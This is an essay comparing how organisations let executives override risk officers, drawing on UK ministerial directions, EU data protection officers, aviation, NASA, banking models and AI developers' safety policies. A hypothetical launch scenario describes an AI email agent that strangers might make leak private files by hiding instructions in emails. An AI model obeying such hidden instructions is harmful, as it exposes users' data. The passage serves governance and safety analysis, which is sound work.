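Written directions used to be rare. The Treasury knew of 25 between 1990 and 1999, and never more than five in a year, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2000 vol 354 cc482-3W* (2000). In 2015 the Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 55 since 1990, only five of them after the 2010 general election.

The institute counted seven ministerial directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Fourteen of the 19 concerned the pandemic, including one for a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals, according to *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (Durrant, 2021). *Directions overview*, a guide to how the civil service works, gives 20 for 2020 and no more than nine for any other year between 1990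 and 2022.

These figures are a poor measure of how often ministers and officials disagree. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide 'statutory cover'* reported that, before Brexit, officials used directions to cover spending on preparations that Parliament hadn't yet passed laws to authorise. The Treasury's guidance on emergencies, *Spending in a Crisis*, also covers the use of directions to let urgent spending go ahead. The public counts may also be too low. When the Treasury was asked in 2026 whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, it replied that it doesn't publish this information (Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026)).

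### The Rwanda scheme

In April 2022 the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, was about to sign an agreement to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would take responsibility for them and their claims. Her permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, objected on 13 April. In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*, Rycroft (2022) found the scheme regular, proper and feasible. But it would be value for money only if it deterred people from entering Britain illegally, and he didn't believe there could be enough evidence that it would. He asked for a written instruction to proceed, and said it was "entirely appropriate" for her to make that judgement.

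Patel (2022) replied the same day, in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*. She accepted that the government couldn't accurately model the deterrent effect from the start, but argued that the asylum system already cost over £1.5 billion a year, that more people would die without action, and that it would be "imprudent" to let missing modelling delay the policy. Green (2022), in *What the Home Secretary’s Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, objected that she had sidestepped the question of value for money. This is slightly unfair, because she did claim "credible invest-to-save arguments in the long term", though she gave no figures for them.

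The government announced the agreement on 14 April, according to *Amnesty UK letter to Permanent Secretary on UK-Rwanda Memorandum*. The Home Office published the two letters on the evening of Saturday 16 April, according to The Independent's *Priti Patel was warned evidence behind Rwanda plan ‘highly uncertain’*, so the public learned of the objection only after the government had committed itself. The direction was the Home Office's second in 30 years, according to BBC News' *Patel personally approved Rwanda plan launch after civil servant concerns*.

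The scheme sent four volunteers and no asylum seekers to Rwanda in more than two years, according to a Home Office statement in HuffPost UK's *The Tories Spent £715 Million Sending No Asylum Seekers To Rwanda*. Labour cancelled it after winning the 2024 election. By then the scheme and a related immigration law had cost an estimated £715 million, according to the Migration Observatory's *The uncertain financial implications of the UK’s Rwanda policy*.

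An officer can be right to object to a plan and still miss the main thing wrong with it. Rycroft passed the scheme as feasible, which was the test it most obviously failed. He did doubt whether removals would deter anyone, but the courts blocked the removals, so nobody found out whether he was right.

Patel didn't have to answer for the result as home secretary either, because she had left the post in September 2022. When the new government published the costs in December 2024, its ministers blamed the Conservatives as a whole.

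### Does publication deter overrides?

Ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or unworkable normally choose something else, according to Durrant. If so, the rule has most of its effect before anyone writes a letter, so counting directions can't measure that effect.

The timing of written directions gives some support to the idea that publicity deters ministers from issuing them. The government adopted a presumption in 2011 that directions would be published, and its official list, *Ministerial Directions*, shows none published between 2011 and 2014. Ministers had issued about two and a half a year in the two decades before the 2010 election. But that election also brought in a different government, and the presumption was still in place when directions reached a record number in 2020. Northern Ireland has a similar rule but began publishing directions routinely only in April 2021,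 according to the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions*. Comparing its numbers before and after that date might be a better test, if the pandemic didn't distort them too much.

Publicity is unlikely to deter a minister who expects voters to approve. Alistair Darling, as chancellor during the 2008 financial crisis, directed Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. Durrant thinks this was politically right, though not the best use of public money by the Treasury's standards. Patel had promoted her asylum policy as tough, so a letter showing that she had insisted on it may have helped her. Publication discourages embarrassing overrides, which aren't necessarily the harmful ones. Ministers can also delay publication. Directions on the Garden Bridge, a proposed crossing of the Thames, and on a dismissed adviser's court case stayed unpublished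 for many months.

Giving written reasons doesn't take much effort either. In February 2026 Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, asked for a direction on an exit payment to the departing Cabinet Secretary, Sir Chris Wormald. In *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer* (Little, 2026), she said she couldn't conclude whether the payment, which exceeded his contractual entitlement, was value for money. By precedent, such payments were also for the prime minister to authorise, because a Cabinet Secretary helps manage the permanent secretaries. She suggested that the prime minister could take into account the public interest in settling the matter and the need to avoid distracting the government.

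In *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, Starmer (2026) repeated both considerations the same day, said he was satisfied and told her to proceed. This isn't surprising if officials normally draft both the request and the direction, as *Ministerial Directions*, a page of examples from the civil service guide, explains. When the objector's staff write both letters, the person overriding the objection may have little to do but sign.

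The rule moves blame to the person who made the decision, which is fair. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants a direction as "protection" for when they appear before a parliamentary committee. This gives officials a reason to ask for one when in doubt. A dated request also gives the objector the written proof that Claudia Russ Anderson lacked at Wells Fargo.

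On this evidence, publication reliably records who decided and probably prevents some overrides that ministers couldn't defend in public, though nobody knows how many. It comes too late to stop an override once the minister has signed the direction, because the rule doesn't require the minister to wait before acting on it.

### The EU's data protection officer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a *data protection officer*. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, though an employer can still dismiss them for something like theft. The officer advises the organisation and monitors its compliance but can't veto anything,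 and the organisation remains responsible for obeying the law.

Suppose a hospital group wants software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The group probably has to write an assessment of the risks to patients' privacy and must ask the officer for advice. The officer advises against using records of mental illness because staff might see them, but management thinks the records improve the predictions. Management is allowed to use them despite the officer's advice.

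The *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers* (2017), issued jointly by the EU's national regulators, recommend that an organisation record its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. The privacy assessment should include a specific written justification for the rejection. An officer who thinks a decision breaks the law should also be able to put a dissenting opinion to top management.

The hospital group keeps these reasons in its own files, so the managers who rejected the advice may expect no outsider to read them. An accounting officer sends the papers to the auditor within days, even if the minister objects. The data protection record matters mainly if something goes wrong, because a regulator investigating a leak can demand it.

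A stronger rule applies when the assessment shows a high risk that the group can't reduce. The group must then consult the regulator before it starts, although the group itself writes the assessment that determines whether this rule applies. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen for complex cases, and can forbid the use of the data.

### What an override can cost

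An override clause can take several forms, and a company may combine them.

| Clause | What it costs the person who overrides |
|---|---|
| Silence | Perhaps an argument about whether they had the authority |
| The chief executive may proceed | Nothing beyond the decision itself |
| Written reasons | An hour or two, and a signed document that a court or regulator may later demand |
| Board consent | The work of persuading directors, who may refuse and will remember the dispute |
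| A timed hold | Several days' delay, whether or not the officer is right |
| Notice to a regulator or the public | Hostile questions, bad publicity or an investigation |

The drawbacks are hardest to predict when a policy doesn't say whether the chief executive can overrule the risk officer, as with Anthropic's scaling policy. Depending on how cautious the chief executive is, they might treat the officer's refusal as final or ignore it. A clause that lets the chief executive proceed despite a refusal at least makes clear who decides. OpenAI's framework goes further and lets its leadership decide without waiting for its safety advisers.

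Written reasons are more useful if the clause lists what they must cover. It could require a chief executive to state the officer's objection in terms the officer accepts, estimate how likely the harm is, say who would suffer it, and name the evidence that would lead the company to withdraw the product. Starmer's letter would fail that standard. Lawyers may advise a chief executive to write as little as possible, because anything in the document could appear in a lawsuit.

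Board consent moves the decision to people who don't report to the chief executive, although they may know only what the chief executive tells them. A timed hold gives them a chance to find out more if it lasts long enough, so three days are of little help when a test takes two weeks. Timing also matters for notice to a regulator, because notice sent after the launch comes too late for the regulator to intervene and helps only with the investigation. If the details would help an attacker, the company could follow the British practice of telling the auditor at once and the public later.

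Michael Griffin had to defend to reporters his decision to launch the shuttle mission STS-121 over two written objections, even though no clause required him to give reasons. Few companies face that much scrutiny, so their rules need to require anyone who overrides the risk officer to give reasons.

The more a chief executive would lose by overriding an objection, the more reason they have to persuade the officer to withdraw it. If the objection is withdrawn, as happened at Thiokol before the Challenger launch, no override takes place. A clause should therefore require the company to record withdrawn objections too, with the officer's own explanation.

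### One launch under four designs

To see how the designs differ, suppose the product in the Monday example is an AI model that reads customers' emails and files and acts on them. On the Thursday before the launch, the risk officer notices that nobody has tested whether a stranger could make the model send out private files by hiding instructions in an email. The test would take two weeks, starting on Monday (Day 0). Each week of delay would cost the company $3 million, and the chief executive wants to launch.

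All the details of this scenario are invented. If the officer is right, attackers discover the flaw six days after launch and steal files from 40 customers. The company switches the model off two days later and spends three weeks fixing it. If the officer is wrong, the model ignores hidden instructions and launching on Day 0 does no harm.

| Design | Documents | If the officer is right | If the officer is wrong |
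|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation only | Officer's memo | Launch on Day 0, theft, model off from Day 8 to Day 29 | Launch on Day 0, no loss |
| Chief executive may override with written reasons | Memo; signed reasons, copied to the chair of the board's risk committee | The same, if she signs | Launch on Day 0, no loss |
| Only the board may override | Memo; product head's reply; minutes of the vote | Launch on Day 3 and the same theft, if the board overrides | Launch on Day 3, about $1.3 million lost |
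| Binding veto | Refusal naming the missing test; test report | Launch on Day 35, $15 million lost, no theft | Launch on Day 14, $6 million lost |

With only a right to escalate, the officer emails the memo on Thursday night. The chief executive reads it on Sunday, thinks the risk is small and doesn't have to answer. After the theft, the memo is the only evidence that she was warned, and she can claim she took it for a routine caution.

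If she has to sign written reasons, she may still launch on Monday. But she has to explain on Saturday why the test can wait, and "customers are expecting it" will look weak next to a description of stolen files. She may think of a compromise, such as launching with the model's ability to send email turned off until the test is done. The committee chair also gets a copy before the launch, in time to call her.

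If only the board can override, the launch has to wait until five directors can meet by video on Wednesday. They know less about the model than either colleague, so the vote may depend on who explains the issue better. If they vote to wait for the test, the result is the same as under the veto. If they override and customers lose their files, the directors share the responsibility, which makes them poor judges of what went wrong.

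With a binding veto, no customer loses any files. If the officer is wrong, the company loses $6 million for nothing, and the product head will bring it up at the next disagreement. An unclear result would be worse. Suppose the model obeys one hidden instruction in 10,000. The officer thinks that rate is too high, and the chief executive thinks it is better than most human assistants would do. Somebody could settle the argument within days under the other three designs, but a veto keeps the product off the market until the team improves it, the officer relents or the company replaces the officer.

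The veto costs $6 million more than launching on Monday, whether or not the flaw exists, because a real flaw takes three weeks to fix either way. The veto is worth having if the probability of a flaw multiplied by the harm from the theft exceeds $6 million. At a probability of 10%, the harm would have to be more than $60 million. Suppose it is $100 million, of which the company would bear $20 million and its customers the rest. The expected loss is then $2 million for the company and $10 million in total, so a chief executive will launch if she counts only the company's loss and wait if she counts everyone's. A clause requiring her to estimate the customers' losses in writing would at least make it obvious whether she had counted them.

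## Accountability and overruling compared across the cases

The four designs for the email-reading model differ mainly in who may overrule the risk officer. Real organisations also differ in what happens during a dispute and who has to explain a bad result.

| Case | Who can say no, and on what grounds | Who can overturn the no | If nobody decides | Who learns of the dispute, and who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
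| US airline flight, before departure | Captain or dispatcher; set limits and judgement | Nobody at the airline | Flight waits | No report required; both answer, with their certificates |
| Same flight, in the air | Captain or dispatcher, if it is unsafe to continue | Captain, on safety grounds | Captain must act | FAA, if anyone departs from the rules; mainly the captain |
| US government rocket launch | Flight control officer; range criteria and some judgement | Range commander, by written waiver | A hold stays in place | Range keeps the waiver; commander |
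| US commercial rocket launch | Company's safety official can only raise concerns | Mission director | Launch waits for the director | Mission director; company answers to the FAA |
| Starship SN8, 2020 | FAA; legal risk limit | Nobody lawfully, but SpaceX ran the countdown | Launch should have waited | Public heard eight weeks later; SpaceX |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol; engineering judgement | Thiokol's own managers | Launch would probably have waited | Marshall managers, not NASA's top officials; a presidential commission investigated |
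| Shuttle mission STS-121, 2006 | Safety chief and chief engineer; judgement | NASA's Administrator | Launch waits | Administrator and the public; Administrator |
| US Navy submarines | Technical authority and safety office; written standards | Nobody named; certifying official resolves dissent | Sea trials wait | Certifying official |
| Medicine batch in the EU | Qualified Person; registered specification | Nobody, though another Qualified Person may certify | Batch stays in quarantine | Register shows approvals only; Qualified Person and company |
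| US research on people | Review board; criteria and judgement | Nobody at the institution, though another board may approve | Study waits | Other boards may never hear; the board that approved, and the researchers |
| Mortgages in Berg's study | Risk manager; judgement | Not stated | Loan waits | Bank blames risk managers for excessive defaults |
| EU bank with an optional risk veto | Head of risk; decisions below board level | Whoever hears the appeal | Loan or trade waits | Board, as the bank's rules provide |
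| Wells Fargo sales goals | Group risk officer could only challenge | Head of the division | Goals stayed in force | Board learned late; executives, risk staff and auditors |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Can only recommend; thresholds and judgement | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive may go ahead | Staff may ask for a summary; chief executive |
| OpenAI's board committee | Committee can halt a release; judgement | Possibly the nonprofit's full board | Unclear | Not published |
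| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, apparently; benefits against risks | No rule | Models already in use stay in use | Board and Trust, after approval; officer and chief executive |
| Meta's AI models | Director of Alignment and Risk, when setting thresholds | Chief AI Officer, apparently, at release | Release waits for the Chief AI Officer | Not stated; Chief AI Officer |
| Microsoft's AI models | AI governance executives; remaining risk | Not stated | Release waits | Not stated |
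| Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI | No risk officer with a stated power to refuse | Not stated | Mostly not stated | Mostly not stated |
| British government spending | Accounting officer; four written tests | Minister, by written direction | Spending waits | Parliament and the auditor; minister |
| EU data protection | Data protection officer can only advise | Top management | Management may proceed after asking for advice | The organisation's own files; the organisation |

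The firmest refusals within an organisation concern flights, batches and studies, which recur many times a year. OpenAI's committee is the closest equivalent among the AI developers.

### The arguments for a veto

The case for a binding veto rests on three premises:

1. People who profit from a launch underrate its risks.
2. If they can ignore the risk officer's objections, they eventually will.
3. If they can't, they will consult the officer early and propose safer launches.

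The mortgage study supports the claim about profit, since loan officers paid by volume approved worse loans than salaried risk managers did. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Bouvard and Lee (2016), in *Risk Management Failures*, model financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities. Checking risks is a greater disadvantage when time is short, and each firm that stops checking puts the others under more pressure. Every firm can then rationally drop its checks, even though this leaves the firms worse off as a group.

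Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone. But a risk officer may also find that reason convincing, as Jared Kaplan apparently did, in which case a veto changes nothing. The premise is a good argument for giving a say to someone who doesn't profit from the launch, but that person could be a director or a regulator just as well as a risk officer.

Officials who can overrule an objection do not always do so. British ministers could always overrule their accounting officers but for decades seldom did, whereas NASA's Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived a launch constraint he had imposed himself. When a minister overrules an accounting officer, the letter doing so goes to Parliament, but NASA's top officials never heard about Mulloy's waivers. Objections seem to lose their force when overriding them is easy and invisible, and a clause that makes overrides harder and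 more visible might fix that as well as a veto would.

### How a risk manager can improve a proposal

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled how the need for approval can change what people propose. A trader picks one of two assets, and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. Each asset makes money in one state of the world and loses money in the other. They are worth the same on average, but the riskier one pays more when it succeeds. The trader prefers the riskier asset because she shares in the gains but not the losses.

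Before she chooses, a public signal indicates which asset will succeed. It is right with probability p, which is more than half. If it favours the safer asset, she will pick that one only if

p × A₁ × G₁ > (1 − p) × A₂ × G₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the chances that the risk manager approves the safer and the riskier asset, and G₁ and G₂ are her rewards if they succeed.

If the signal is right 70% of the time and the risk manager approves everything, the trader will go against the signal whenever the riskier asset pays her more than 2.3 times as much. If he instead approves 80% of purchases that match the signal and 40% of those that don't, the riskier asset has to pay her more than 4.7 times as much before she goes against it. The chance of refusal alone often changes her choice, so he may rarely need to refuse the wrong asset.

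This effect weakens if the trader's bonus rises more steeply with large gains, if the risky asset becomes riskier, or if the risk manager shares in the gains, as Anthropic's founders do. The trader may also be able to reward the risk manager for approving, perhaps with a better job on the trading floor. Heads of risk at HBOS similarly hoped for promotion. Landier and colleagues also cite Société Générale, which lost about €5 billion through the trader Jérôme Kerviel. The bank's inquiry described collusion between Kerviel and an employee in the office that processed trades.

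Their remedy is to charge the risk manager more capital for a purchase that goes against the evidence. In the model, a large enough charge always works, but the remedy depends on good information. UBS, which lost billions on American mortgages, had passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting for the risk of what they did with it. An AI company could do something similar by requiring a longer trial or a smaller release when test results are poor.

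The trader in this model can't hide anything or avoid the risk manager, but real people can. Some loan officers in Berg's study altered their figures to escape review. A veto is therefore more likely to improve proposals if the officer can check the facts and everyone has to go through the same officer.

### Ownership, blame and caution

The Qualified Person's role suggests that whoever launches a product can be accountable for its risk even when someone else has the final say, contrary to a common objection. The company remains responsible for its medicine, and a business head who needs a second approval has still chosen to launch.

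Evidence from banking gives the objection some support. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer, and suggests that the new officers themselves favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise risk-adjusted returns. However, appointing a risk officer isn't the same as giving one a veto.

A business head may also use the officer's approval as an excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested how people assign blame for a delegated decision. One player could split 20 points evenly among four people, or give 9 each to himself and a partner and 1 each to the other two. He could instead let the partner choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. When the partner made the unfair choice, players mostly punished the partner and punished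 the person who had delegated very little. Players delegated three times as often when they could be punished as when they couldn't.

Withholding the veto may not protect the officer, however. The OCC pursued Claudia Russ Anderson even though she had no veto. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that blame shifted even to intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The experiments involved small sums and strangers, but they suggest that an officer needs a written record of who decided what, with or without a veto.

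Blame can also make an officer too cautious. Suppose a harmful launch costs a company as much as five sound ones earn. The company should then launch whenever the probability of harm is below about 17%. If a harmful launch would hurt the officer's career 100 times as much as a needless hold, the officer will approve only when it is below about 1%.

Few of the veto holders in these cases look that cautious. Berg's risk managers approved most applications even though their bank blamed them for defaults, and Coast IRB passed a fake device. Pressure from colleagues or customers pushes veto holders toward approval, but a company can't rely on it to balance the pressure to be cautious. It would do better to hold the officer responsible for needless delays as well as for bad launches.

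### What people tell a veto holder

The remaining objection is that people share less with a veto holder they fear. Suppose a model needs between 0 and 100 more days of testing, only the product team knows how many, and the team always wants ten fewer. If the chief executive asks for the number, the team will understate it. She will allow for that, so the team will understate it further, until she can learn nothing from a precise figure.

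In the standard model of such talk, the team can credibly tell her only whether the right number of days is above or below 70. She then orders 85 days if it is above and 35 if it is below, and misses the right number by 14.5 days on average. If she lets the team decide, it misses by at most 10 days.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate rather than ask for advice if their conflict is small relative to the superior's uncertainty. If the team wanted to skip 40 days of testing, the chief executive could learn nothing from its advice. She would do better to order 50 days of testing and miss the right length by 25 days on average than to let the team decide and miss it by 32.

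Dessein also found that a superior who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict is extreme. A subordinate who fears refusal has a reason to propose what will pass instead of what the facts suggest. Marino (2007) replied in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that a veto is better, however small the conflict, if poor proposals are common enough and the veto makes the subordinate drop them. Berg's results fit this reply if loan officers stopped submitting some bad loans.

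*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) considers an adviser who always prefers a bold policy to a mild one, and a mild one to none, regardless of which policy is right. Each is equally likely to be right. The policy maker gains 1 from the right policy and loses 3 from the wrong one, so without good advice, doing nothing is best. But the policy maker can promise to approve every mild proposal and only half the bold ones. If the adviser values the bold policy at 2 and the mild one at 1, either proposal is worth 1 to her, and she has no reason to lie. The policy maker can then expect a gain of 0.75.

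No company should decide a launch at random, but it could require much more evidence before a worldwide release than before a small trial. That would also make overclaiming less attractive.

Which of these results applies to a launch depends mostly on who would be harmed. If the main danger is an embarrassing bug, the product team and the company want nearly the same thing, and Dessein's case for delegation is strong. If outsiders would be harmed, the team's aims may be very different from those of an officer who counts everyone's losses, and Dessein makes an exception for differences that large. His model also assumes that the superior can't check what the subordinate says, but the careful review boards in the GAO's test could demand documents.

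Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, describe a weaker check that needs no formal veto. One person chooses a project and another carries it out. If the person carrying it out has different preferences, the person choosing has more reason to follow the evidence, and the choice is more credible. But people work less hard on projects they dislike. A risk officer has this kind of influence only if the launch needs the officer's work. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, so its members have little such influence.

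### How to measure routine overruling

A company can find out whether overruling has become routine if it keeps the right records. For each launch, it should write down:

- whether the officer saw the proposal
- whether the officer objected, on what evidence, and how likely they thought harm was
- whether the objection ended in a change to the product, a withdrawal, a refusal or an override, and who decided
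- what harm or near misses followed within a fixed period, such as two years

The *override rate* is the share of objections that end in an override. A rate near zero may mean that executives listen, that the officer objects only when sure of winning, or that colleagues talk the officer out of objecting, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch.

An overruling rate near one is just as hard to interpret. In the example of 100 proposals, 73% of the objections were mistaken. A chief executive who knew which ones were mistaken would overturn only those, and one who overturned 75% of objections regardless of merit would have almost the same rate. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, a chief executive with that knowledge would overturn more than 99% of objections.

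A company can tell these two chief executives apart by the outcomes of their overrides. None of the all-knowing one's overrides would lead to harm, but 27% of the indiscriminate one's would, compared with 1% of the launches the officer had approved. It should therefore compare what happens after overrides with what happens after approvals.

A firm can learn only a limited amount from a small number of overrides. Ten harmless overrides are consistent with a true rate of harm as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Near misses provide more evidence, as do the results of any tests the officer asked for. Those test results are often the only way to tell whether a hold was justified.

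Officers could also distort the figures by objecting to everything to protect themselves. Argyres and Mui argue in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent* that rules requiring people to argue from logic can preserve useful dissent and discourage self-serving objections. A company could count only objections that name a specific danger or a missing piece of evidence.

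No organisation in the table seems to publish its objections, overrides and outcomes together. Even Britain's published ministerial directions leave out the cases in which a minister backed down before issuing one.

### Why some refusals held

Any comparison of refusals is biased towards those that failed, because a disaster leads to an investigation and a cancelled launch seldom does. This limits the comparison, but in the cases where a refusal held, the default was not to launch. A loan without approval was not paid out, and the GAO's fake device did not proceed at the two boards that wanted more documents. The same default didn't prevent the Challenger launch, because Thiokol's managers changed their answer, or the SN8 launch, because SpaceX controlled the countdown. The default works only if the people who want to launch can neither give the missing approval themselves nor launch without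 it.

Written criteria can also be waived or ignored. Mulloy could waive his own written constraint, and nobody at Credit Suisse enforced the limits on Archegos. Under SUBSAFE and the FAA's launch rules, the people who want to go ahead can't grant their own waivers, which probably matters more than how precise the criteria are.

An outside employer or licence helps most when the organisation stands to lose a lot from a refusal. Dispatchers and Qualified Persons answer to a regulator for what they approve, so they have something to lose by giving in. Berg's risk managers worked for the bank and apparently had no such licence, yet their refusals had an effect, perhaps because one lost mortgage matters little to a bank. Thiokol's executives were outside NASA but depended on it for business, which gave them a reason to give in.

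Protection from dismissal makes people more willing to object, but it doesn't require managers to act on the objection. EU law protects data protection officers unusually well, yet managers may still reject their advice. Indirect evidence suggests that independence is still useful. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) found that firms were less profitable when a smaller share of their executives were independent, meaning that they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took over. This is only a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than safety, but a company could easily check whether its chief executive chose the risk officer.

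Whether someone refuses depends partly on their access to information. Jesse Moore couldn't stop the Challenger launch over an objection he had never heard. But information isn't always enough, since the dispatcher of Flight 1420 knew about the storm and still suggested hurrying.
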